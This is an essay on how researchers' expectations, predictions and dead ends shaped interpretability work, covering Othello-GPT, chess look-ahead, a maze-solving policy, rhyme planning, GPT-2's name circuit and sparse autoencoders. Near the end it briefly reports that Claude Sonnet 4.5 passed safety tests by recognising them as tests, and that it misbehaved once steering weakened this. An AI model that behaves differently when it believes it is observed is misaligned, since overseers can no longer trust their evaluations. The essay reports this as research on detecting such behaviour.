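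The paper illustrates the difficulty with an example from Wattenberg. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, so one could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity that matters. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

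This objection is weaker than it looks for Othello, because Nanda did not have to invent a strange feature to save the hypothesis. Describing pieces as "mine" or "theirs" is simple, works the same way for all 64 squares, and is something the rules for legal moves depend on. Adding the corresponding directions to the network's activations also changes its moves as expected. But neither Nanda nor Olah would have known from the hypothesis alone to look for this feature. By Nanda's account, Olah predicted only that there was some linear representation underneath.

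### Could someone have worked it out by reasoning?

*Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a student report from Harvard by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, makes the answer look easy to deduce. The network computes its move predictions by a linear transformation of its last layer's activations, so the students lean towards thinking that it should represent the board linearly too. They add that a two-layer probe may be powerful enough to produce a board state that the network doesn't represent. And since the network plays both sides, and a legal move depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, "my piece" and "your piece" are more natural categories than black and white. Their linear probes for these categories reached 99.5% accuracy.

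Chiu and colleagues already knew the answer when they worked out this reasoning, though their account can read as if the reasoning led to a successful test. They state that another researcher (Nanda) had made the observation first in a blog post, which "directly influenced our course of investigations". A later version of their work, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), mentions the post under related work. Their reasoning is sound, and it doesn't require a neuron or a patching experiment.

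Someone could have had the idea without following Nanda's reasoning. He later learned that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go, so someone who knew that work might have tried it on Othello. But Li's team understood the game and the network very well, had good reason to want their linear probes to succeed, and did not think of it, which suggests that the idea was harder to have than it now appears.

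### Where the hypothesis made a difference

Nanda says that Li's paper fascinated him, but that something about it "felt off". The methods seemed too powerful to him. He believed that if people really understood a network, they should be able to read and change its representations with simple tools such as linear probes. He might have studied Othello-GPT even without this belief, since he also liked the finding about the board, but he would have had less reason to think that the failure of linear probes needed explaining.

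Nanda wrote about this suspicion after he had solved the problem, so it could be partly hindsight, but two details in his account of the process make it more believable. His one definite idea at the start was to find out what the non-linear probe was computing. When he saw the pattern in the neurons, the thought he wrote down was about why linear probes fail, so that puzzle must already have been on his mind.

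Between those two points, the hypothesis seems to have contributed very little. Someone convinced that the board representation was non-linear could have changed the same move, patched the same neurons, found L5N1393, averaged the same 30 boards and flipped the colours. Nanda relied on a good deal of background theory here, including the idea that a single neuron might detect something recognisable, but none of it suggested the distinction between "mine" and "theirs", which he got from the neurons.

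The hypothesis mattered again once he had the flipped board. Without it, he could have noted that a few neurons respond to whose turn it is and moved on, as he nearly did. Because he expected linear features and knew that linear probes had failed, he saw that the flip might explain the failure and tested that first. Dufay's rule about electrified bodies similarly gave Dufay a reason to follow up an odd result, though it didn't predict what he would find.

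The linear representation hypothesis would deserve more credit if Nanda had carried out his original plan of taking apart one of Li's non-linear probes. He might well have found that the probe combined whose turn it was with whose disc it was, and the suspicion that came from the hypothesis would then have led him almost directly to the answer.

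## What happens when researchers begin with an expectation?

Nanda began the Othello project suspecting that the network was simpler than it looked, but he had no particular feature in mind. Other researchers have described more definite expectations. Erik Jenner expected a chess network to do something like search through future moves, and Alex Turner expected a maze-solving network to have several goals. Adam Shai and his colleagues calculated a shape that they expected to find inside a transformer. A team at Anthropic expected to find that a language model didn't plan its rhymes, but found that it did.

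### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, and even without the search program it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether the network considers future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position.

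Jenner, who led the project, published his reflections on it with the results. He had been fairly convinced that any network this strong must do something like search, but much less sure that he could find clear signs of it. He had started out wanting to learn what gets in the way when researchers try to understand a complicated algorithm in broad outline, rather than from chess itself. He had separately heard that one of OpenAI's language models played chess surprisingly well. He gave this account after the project, and he doesn't mention writing down a prediction beforehand.

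Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can patch one square at a time. In the paper's main example, white sacrifices a knight on g6, black has to take it with a pawn, and white mates by moving a rook to h4. The team made a small change to the position and patched activations from the changed version into the original. Patching h4 in the middle layers had a large effect, although the rook would not get there until white's next turn. Across all the puzzles, patching the square where the player's second move lands in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

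Jenner writes that this was one of the team's early experiments and that the result surprised them. They had expected the changed square and the first move's landing square to matter, because of how the network is built. Their first idea for the project was to train probes for future board positions, but that would have required guessing how the network represents such a position and what it does when several futures are plausible. So Jenner expected the network to look ahead, but did not foresee that the landing square of a later move would hold the information.

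The paper presents the same result as a successful prediction. Jenner and colleagues note that the network scores a move using only the squares where the piece starts and lands. They guess that it handles future moves the same way, and infer that patching those squares should have unusually large effects. This is good reasoning, and somebody may have had a version of it before the experiment. But it also implies that starting squares could matter, which they mostly don't, and the team can't fully explain why the opponent's reply shows up so weakly. If the team had been confident in this argument beforehand, the importance of h4 should not have surprised them so much.

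They describe their next discovery more openly. They patched every attention head and found that one, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often attends from the square where the first move lands to the square where the third will land (each player's turn counts as a move). Setting that one attention value to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 values together. According to the contribution statement, Vasil Georgiev ran several exploratory experiments, was the first to notice this head, and conjectured what it does. The statement also credits two other authors with having "helped develop the story for the paper".

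The team's best-known number comes from a probe whose design they copied from this head. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = h_yᵀ UᵀV h₁ + c

where h_y is the network's list of numbers for square y, h₁ is the list for the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for where the third move will land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Nobody could have designed this probe in this way without knowing about the head.

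The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500. They discarded every puzzle that Leela got wrong and every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since a position that a weak network gets right probably doesn't need look-ahead. They also used the weaker network to choose the small changes for patching, keeping those that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's.

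The paper presents this filtering as part of the setup. Jenner recalls that the team began with ordinary tactical puzzles and got promising but noisy results, which became cleaner as soon as they removed the easy puzzles. This calls for some caution, because researchers who choose their data partly by how clear the results look can exaggerate an effect. I don't think it undermines the finding, since the team had an independent reason for the filter and had already seen the same effects in some of the unfiltered puzzles. But the filter did change the mix of puzzles. In 83% of those that remained, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The results are weaker for puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

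Jenner and colleagues write "look-ahead" rather than "search" because every puzzle they used has a single best line of play. Jenner considers comparing lines an important part of search, and a network can represent the moves on one line without comparing it with others. It could examine one promising line and, if that turns out badly, fall back on some safe move. He strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence, so the paper claims less than he believed at the start. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that the network considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network's learned preferences override look-ahead.

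### A mouse with several goals

Turner's expectation came from shard theory, an account of how training with rewards produces something like values. On AXRP, Quintin Pope explained that reward is "the chisel that shapes those values" rather than what the trained system values. Reward leaves the system with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. For example, someone tidying the kitchen might hide the Oreos from themselves because their preference for being fit is active then, and they know that another preference will take over when they see the packet.

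Turner's team studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

This team did write down predictions. Shortly before it published its results in March 2023, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to make their own. (TurnTrout is Turner's username.) He explained that team members had been recording predictions individually throughout the project, to protect themselves from hindsight and to notice when they really were surprised. He also promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. His questions included:

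- Which features of a maze make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese?
- Can a linear probe halfway through the network locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy?
- What percentage of the activations would the team have to edit by hand to send the mouse to a range of chosen places?
- Does the network have a single objective, several goals that become active in different contexts, or something weirder?

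On the last question, the team concluded that there were several goals. Four readers had put the probability of a single objective at 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. Three of them were right to doubt it, but only one gave several goals a probability above 50%, and two thought something weirder was more likely. One reader gave a 90% chance that the cheese's closeness to the corner would matter, and this turned out to be the strongest factor.

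Readers were more sceptical about editing. Five of them gave a 1% to 40% chance that changing 0.01% of the activations would be enough to redirect the mouse in at least 75% of mazes. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) reported that they could often redirect it by changing one of the 32,768 activations at a layer halfway through the network, or about 0.003%. This doesn't show the readers were wrong, because the method was unreliable when the target was far from the upper right and may not have met the 75% threshold. Another reader was 75% confident that the team couldn't get the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of the largest mazes even a third of the time. Turner's rough guess afterwards was a success rate of 50% for the top-left and 14% for the bottom-right.

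Turner also promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, but no scored version seems to have followed. The team's predictions would best show what shard theory implied, but they are known only from remarks in the results post, although the readers' forecasts are public.

The clearest example is Turner's expectation, based on shard theory, that cheese a short straight-line distance away should attract the mouse even if the path to it is long. If a network simply prefers rewards that arrive sooner, only the number of steps to the cheese should matter. Testing Turner's expectation was the one behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began, and the team found the effect.

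Later analysis made the theory's most distinctive prediction look weaker. This was the prediction that the straight-line distance between the cheese and the fork where the mouse must choose affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. In the team's final statistics, three distances together predict whether it does with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it does. The straight-line distance has the least support of the three. Accuracy falls only to 81.7% without it, but to 75.9% without the cheese's distance from the corner. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, the team found that dropping the straight-line distance made no difference, and Turner said that he would no longer have made it a headline result.

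Shard theory also seems to have misled the team for a while. They expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so when the mouse went to neither place, they dismissed this as an exception. They realised only late in the project that the mouse's goals were more complicated.

The most useful technique came from an experiment that Turner tried almost immediately. He ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and subtracted this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. In the results post, the team attributes the idea to other researchers' work on a "truth vector". But when a reader asked what this had to do with shard theory, Turner replied that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without the theory, though he hadn't yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved.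 These explanations are compatible, since he could have borrowed the method from the other researchers and taken from shard theory the idea that a network's goals have removable parts.

Peli Grietzer then looked through the parts of the network that the cheese vector affected and found channel 55, a grid of numbers that are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive numbers would move the mouse. He tried it "in a fit of passion", and it worked. The team had made a point of recording its predictions, but Turner didn't record one before this experiment, which produced the team's most striking result.

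Turner recorded a 60% chance that vectors like the cheese vector could change a language model's values without retraining. That isn't a very bold forecast, but he made it after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes. Researchers have since used the technique, now known as steering vectors, on many language models. The *Team Shard* page of MATS, the research training programme that hosted the project, now lists steering vectors among the insights that shard theory "has helped unlock".

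The formal paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), doesn't mention shard theory or the recorded predictions. It starts from the problem that a network can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Some of the theory's ideas appear under other names, as in the claim that the network has "multiple, context-dependent goals". The paper presents the idea that channel 55 and ten similar channels track the cheese as a hypothesis to test. If they do, copying their activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should change what the mouse does. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

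In the Othello paper, the linear representation hypothesis seems to have become more prominent after the result. Here the team's theory became less prominent, and someone who knew only the paper would conclude that they had no particular theory.

### Calculating the answer first

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) describe a much more specific expectation in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. James Crutchfield and other physicists have developed the theory since the 1980s.

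A hypothetical machine has three hidden states. In state A it prints 0 and moves to B. In B it prints 1 and moves to C. In C it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A. An observer who knows these rules sees only the digits and has to work out which state the machine is in.

At first each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the machine prints 0. It would certainly do this from A, half the time from C, and never from B, so it was in A with probability 2/3 and in C with probability 1/3. It has since moved on, from A to B or from C to A. The observer now gives B a probability of 2/3 and A a probability of 1/3. Repeating the calculation for other sequences gives these beliefs:

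| Digits so far | A | B | C | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In three of these rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that has a different chance of being 0 in each row. The observer therefore has to distinguish the three beliefs to keep predicting well.

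Each belief is also a point in a triangle whose corners stand for being certain of A, B or C. This example has only a few points. For some other machines, whose output never quite reveals their state, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of such a machine, calculated the correct belief after each sequence, and fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the fractal.

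In the abstract, they write that they "anticipate and then find" this result, which gives the order of events but not their dates. The method is better evidence that the theory came first. Fitting a map to the triangle requires knowing where each sequence belongs in it, so nobody would have run this experiment without computational mechanics or something mathematically equivalent. The method doesn't show how confident the team was or whether it had already tried other machines or layers.

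This expectation left much less room for reinterpretation than the others here. Jenner could have counted many different findings as signs of look-ahead, but a fractal with the wrong shape would have been plainly wrong. The theory implies that a good predictor must keep certain beliefs apart, but the idea that a transformer will store them in a form that a linear map can read comes from the linear representation hypothesis. The theory also doesn't explain how the network calculates the beliefs. The observer in the example updates after every digit, whereas a transformer processes a whole sequence at once through its attention heads.

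The paper puts the theory before the experiment, and in this case that is probably how the work went.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's researchers asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, writes rhyming couplets. A model produces one word at a time, so it could write most of a line before looking for a rhyme, but it could also choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit. In a 2025 summary of the research, Anthropic wrote that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", but found that it did plan ahead.

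This is a retrospective remark, not a recorded prediction, and a member of the team later softened it. When a reader was shocked that the team had doubted the model could plan, the team member replied that they hadn't ruled out planning in general. The member said they had several hypotheses, and planning in poetry wasn't obviously the best one until they saw the evidence.

To find out when the model chooses its rhyme, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the model that breaks its activity into features people can recognise, and traced how these features affect one another. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature,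 the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In both cases the earlier words changed to suit the ending, which would not have happened if the model looked for a rhyme only at the last word.

In the technical paper, the researchers present improvising and planning as two strategies the model might use, then argue for planning. The comparison is fair, but the team discloses which strategy it had set out to support only in the public summary.

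The expectation was false, but it still gave the team a reason to study when the model chooses the last word of a rhyming line. Rhymes are a good place to look for planning because a model that plans would choose that word at a different time from one that doesn't. Someone who was sure that the model plans would have had the same reason to look there, so the search depended on the question rather than on which answer the team expected. Because the team guessed wrong, wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation of the result.

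The researchers' expectation might have been right for another model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* covers Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes and patching on three families of models. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line in all three, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information when it wrote the next line. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) propose simpler tests for this kind of planning, which should make models easier to compare.

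### What the expectations did

| Case | What the team expected | Evidence that the expectation came first | What it did not foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Something like search | Jenner's later account | The importance of the square where a later move lands |
| Maze | Several goals, active in different contexts | Recorded predictions, mostly unpublished | Channel 55 |
| Belief states | A particular pattern of points | The paper's wording, and a method that needs the theory | How the transformer calculates the pattern |
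| Rhymes | No planning | Anthropic's later statement | A rhyme chosen before the line begins |

A detailed expectation allowed a more precise test but made researchers less likely to find anything else. Shai and colleagues used a linear map that could show them whether the fractal was there, but little else. Jenner's team patched every square and then every attention head, so they could find things they had not thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers traced whatever features were active, so they could discover that their expectation was wrong. If they had only trained a probe to detect rhyming at the last word of the line, they could have found what they expected and stopped.

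An expectation can also affect how long researchers keep going. Jenner's first results were noisy, and a researcher who thought that Leela relied on rules of thumb could reasonably have taken them as confirmation and moved on. Jenner was convinced that the network did something like search, so it made sense to suspect the puzzles and look for harder ones. Turner's team also held on to its expectation when the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, but in that case doing so delayed them.

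## Where are the dead ends recorded, and what do they change?

Turner's team admitted that its theory had slowed its work, but most dead ends are left out of papers. Olsson and her co-authors omitted many rounds of experiments from the induction heads paper, and Nanda described his false starts on Othello-GPT in blog posts but not in the paper. Two other lines of work have fuller records. Researchers at Redwood Research traced how the language model GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and several groups developed sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later gave sparse autoencoders a much lower priority.

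### How GPT-2 chooses a name

The natural way to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 sentences. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

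A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same with three main kinds of head:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and turn later heads' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
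3. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads and previous token heads help with the first step. Another group, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the right answer, perhaps because this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

The researchers worked backwards from the model's answer using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one attention head passes directly to chosen later parts of the model. They found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that direct those heads' attention, and so on towards the start of the sentence. At each stage they looked at what the new heads attended to, guessed their function and tested the guess. The paper's account reads as if every step led straight to the next.

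### What misled the team

In a blog post about the project's lessons, the authors write more frankly about two matters that the paper covers in about a sentence each.

In the paper, the team says it chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and has an algorithm that people can understand. In the post, the team calls its approach "streetlight interpretability", because it looked for a behaviour it expected to be able to explain, and adds that this behaviour is probably unrepresentative of what language models do. This weakens the paper's broader claim to provide evidence that people can understand large models in this way, but not its evidence for the circuit. To judge by how much, a reader would need to know how many tasks the team turned down.

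The other is a mistake about ablation. To switch off a head without disrupting the rest of the model, the team replaced the head's output with its average output over many sentences. At first they averaged over sentences of the same kind, all of which repeat a name. This removed the information about which name was repeated, but not the information that some name was. Switching off the duplicate token heads and induction heads therefore seemed to make little difference. The team later averaged over sentences with three different names and no repetition.

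In the paper, Wang and colleagues correctly explain that the first kind of average would leave too much useful information in place. A reader would not guess that they had used it, or that it had hidden the importance of two kinds of head. Their reason for changing the average doesn't depend on the result, and anyone can check it by considering what the average contains. This matters because researchers can change a method after a disappointing result to get the answer they want.

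They did publish their biggest surprise, which came when they switched off every name mover they knew about to check that they had found them all. The score gap fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the originals.

Without that check, the paper would have had a simpler explanation and a better headline number. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score gap, while the full circuit was 0.46 away.

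Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Doubts about this appeared almost immediately, though not in the paper. In November 2022, Nanda discussed the work with three of its authors in a video, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, and his notes list the dropout explanation as an open question. One of them, Arthur Conmy, mentioned that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, seemed to have some backup heads too. GPT-Neo's makers apparently trained it without dropout. After some experiments on GPT-Neo, Conmy wrote in a comment that this kind of compensation probably does happen without dropout, but less.

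### Twenty-six heads or twenty-eight?

The circuit has 26 heads in the preprint's abstract, but 28 in both a 2022 workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues and the ICLR 2023 abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*. Judging by the conference dates, the team seems to have found two more heads after the preprint.

The wording suggests the opposite order, with 26 as the later count. Both 28-head abstracts say the task "requires logical reasoning" and mention "causal interventions and projections", while the 26-head abstract omits the first phrase and mentions only causal interventions. The simplest explanation is that the authors toned the text down in revision. Conference websites often keep the abstract from submission, which would explain why the older number has the later date.

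None of the abstracts identifies which heads changed. The boundary of the circuit was always somewhat uncertain, since the least important heads account for only about 1% of the score gap. Comparing versions shows that the boundary moved, but finding out why would require notes or code from the time.

### Names and prompts that the circuit does not explain

The team used its account of the circuit to predict a failure. If the model excludes repeated names, then mentioning Mary a second time should produce more wrong answers. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra mention was of John instead, the share was 0.4%. One author found these examples after about an hour's thought, but the team concedes that somebody could have found them without the circuit, so its contribution here was to save some time.

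The same numbers also count against the three-step account. When both names are repeated, the procedure crosses out both and leaves no name to choose, so a model that followed it strictly would be right about half the time. GPT-2 small was right more than three-quarters of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) found that the model reuses much of the circuit on such prompts. The isolated circuit did better on these prompts than the whole model, but only because of the way researchers switch off the rest of the model.

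Wang and colleagues had reported results averaged over all names, which also hid how much the model's performance depended on the names. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all nine million sentences that fit one family of the original templates. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.35% of them, and the failures clustered around particular names. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names is about 0.02, compared with 1.8 when she gives it to other people. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the blog post that they couldn't explain why the gap varied so much from sentence to sentence.

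Even the success rate depends on how success is defined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, probably because the right name had to be the model's top prediction among all words, not just score higher than the other name. A critical reviewer had made the authors clarify this distinction before ICLR published the paper.

Variengien, a co-author, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activity from other sentences. About half of the score gap remained, compared with 87% in the paper's own test. The paper had already disclosed a similar weakness. The team had searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently, and found differences almost as large as the original gap.

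The core of the finding has lasted, though. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 and finds that the model uses some of the same parts to answer questions about the colours of objects.

### Splitting activity into features

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

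A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations x and rebuilds them as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, each f is a number, never negative, for how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the sum

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

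The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what the texts have in common.

### Did superposition come first?

Researchers observed neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the cat-and-car neuron in *Zoom In*, before they had worked out the theory of superposition. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers showed that superposition arises in very small artificial networks when features are rarely active. They described three ways to deal with it: build models without it, use dictionary learning to extract the features from ordinary models, or combine the two.

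Three months later, a group at the company Conjecture tried the second. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey et al., 2022), says Anthropic's results prompted the work. They made artificial data from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and found to their "slight surprise" that a very simple autoencoder recovered them. The results on a real language model were unclear, because they couldn't check the features directly and their three indirect checks looked too different from those on the artificial data. They also worried that the method might take more compute than training the model, so building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive" to them.

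*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic tried training networks without superposition and found that this didn't work. The team first thought it was the cleanest approach and spent a significant amount of time on it. They even trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still mixed unrelated features.

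They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the second neuron, which mixes two features.

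Bricken and colleagues also tried several classic forms of dictionary learning before settling on sparse autoencoders, which handle very large datasets better. The team worried that the classic methods were too powerful and might find features that the network itself cannot use.

This is the best evidence so far that theory guided a major line of interpretability research. Both groups gave superposition as their reason for looking for more features than there are neurons, and many standard methods can't find more directions than there are dimensions. Sparse coding was established by the 1990s, and other researchers had already used related methods on neural networks, so somebody might have tried a sparse autoencoder without the theory. But they would have had much less reason to look for 4,096 features in a layer of 512 neurons, as Anthropic did. Bricken and colleagues describe the interim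 report as an independent response to the same theory, although its authors thank Trenton Bricken, so the two groups were in some contact.

Researchers could not tell from the theory which of the three approaches would work. Anthropic began with high hopes for models without superposition and ended up with autoencoders, while the Conjecture group was moving in the opposite direction. One of Anthropic's dead ends also counts slightly against the theory. Mixed neurons had made superposition attractive, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seemed if neurons can mix features without it.

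Sharkey later described what had gone wrong in the interim report. The group had divided the penalty by the number of features, which made good settings harder to find. It had probably trained the autoencoders on the language model too briefly, and it had published a very tentative figure of more than 100,000 features that readers took too seriously. He also thought the penalty makes autoencoders underestimate how active a feature is. A reader gave an example in which the correct value is 2 but the loss, (x − 2)² + x, is lowest at x = 1.5. Sharkey guessed that the report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. Researchers rarely put a number on what would have happened otherwise. He supervised a follow-up by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR in 2024.

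### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it mainly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. The score improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant, and Nanda said in his talk that he hadn't learned much in those months.

The team then tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The team predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In 2025 the team reported its negative results and cut back the work. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but linear probes and steering vectors do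 better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

In December 2025 the team went further and dropped near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal, in favour of problems where it can measure success on a task. Nanda's leading example was Anthropic's problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in safety tests because it could detect that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened this ability by subtracting a steering vector, and the bad behaviour reappeared. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this, despite the effort that had gone into them.

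None of this refutes superposition. A network could hold thousands of overlapping features even if the autoencoder finds the wrong ones, as Sharkey suspects it does.

### Which dead ends change the inference?

Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true can ignore many dead ends. Sharkey's badly scaled penalty and the months Nanda's team spent on its reconstruction score mostly slowed the research, and the later evidence would be just as good without them.

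Other failures are evidence about whether a method works. If sparse autoencoders find the units that a network really uses, we might expect a probe built from those units to do well on new data. The poor results are therefore a reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders find those units, and a reader who knew only the successful demonstrations would be too confident that they do.

The hardest cases to judge are those where researchers tried several analyses and kept the one that worked. Bricken and colleagues wanted a numerical measure of an autoencoder's quality. They first tried the total amount of information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but dropped this measure because it often disagreed with their own impression of how interpretable the features were. Inspecting features by eye became one of their main guides, alongside reconstruction error, how often features were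 active, and artificial data. Their finding that the features were interpretable therefore came from a method they had adjusted partly to make the features look interpretable.

"Towards Monosemanticity" reports checks that gave its researchers some protection against fooling themselves. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic, an effect they had not used to train the autoencoder. They also found a very similar feature in a second network that started from different random weights. They disclose that they chose the features they examined most closely because those were easy to analyse, and they published the features from 90 autoencoders for readers to browse.

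These checks are stronger for the Arabic feature than for sparse autoencoders in general. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), autoencoders get broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Features that look meaningful can therefore come from patterns in the text, so a good score doesn't show that the network learned them.

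### Is rich structure enough?

Olah and Jermyn, two Anthropic researchers, defend judging results by eye in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that interpretability is too young to rely on summary numbers, because nobody yet knows which numbers matter. Their own team had tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders, and the numbers looked promising, but when people inspected the features, they realised the numbers were misleading.

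Olah and Jermyn's main test for a visual finding is the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. Their example is Robert Hooke, who saw cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century. His discovery would be real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

Simple arithmetic supports them. If a pattern has probability p of arising by chance in one attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is at most n × p. If p is one in a trillion, a thousand unreported attempts raise the probability to at most one in a billion. A test that false hypotheses pass 5% of the time has no such margin, as the example of the twenty false hypotheses showed.

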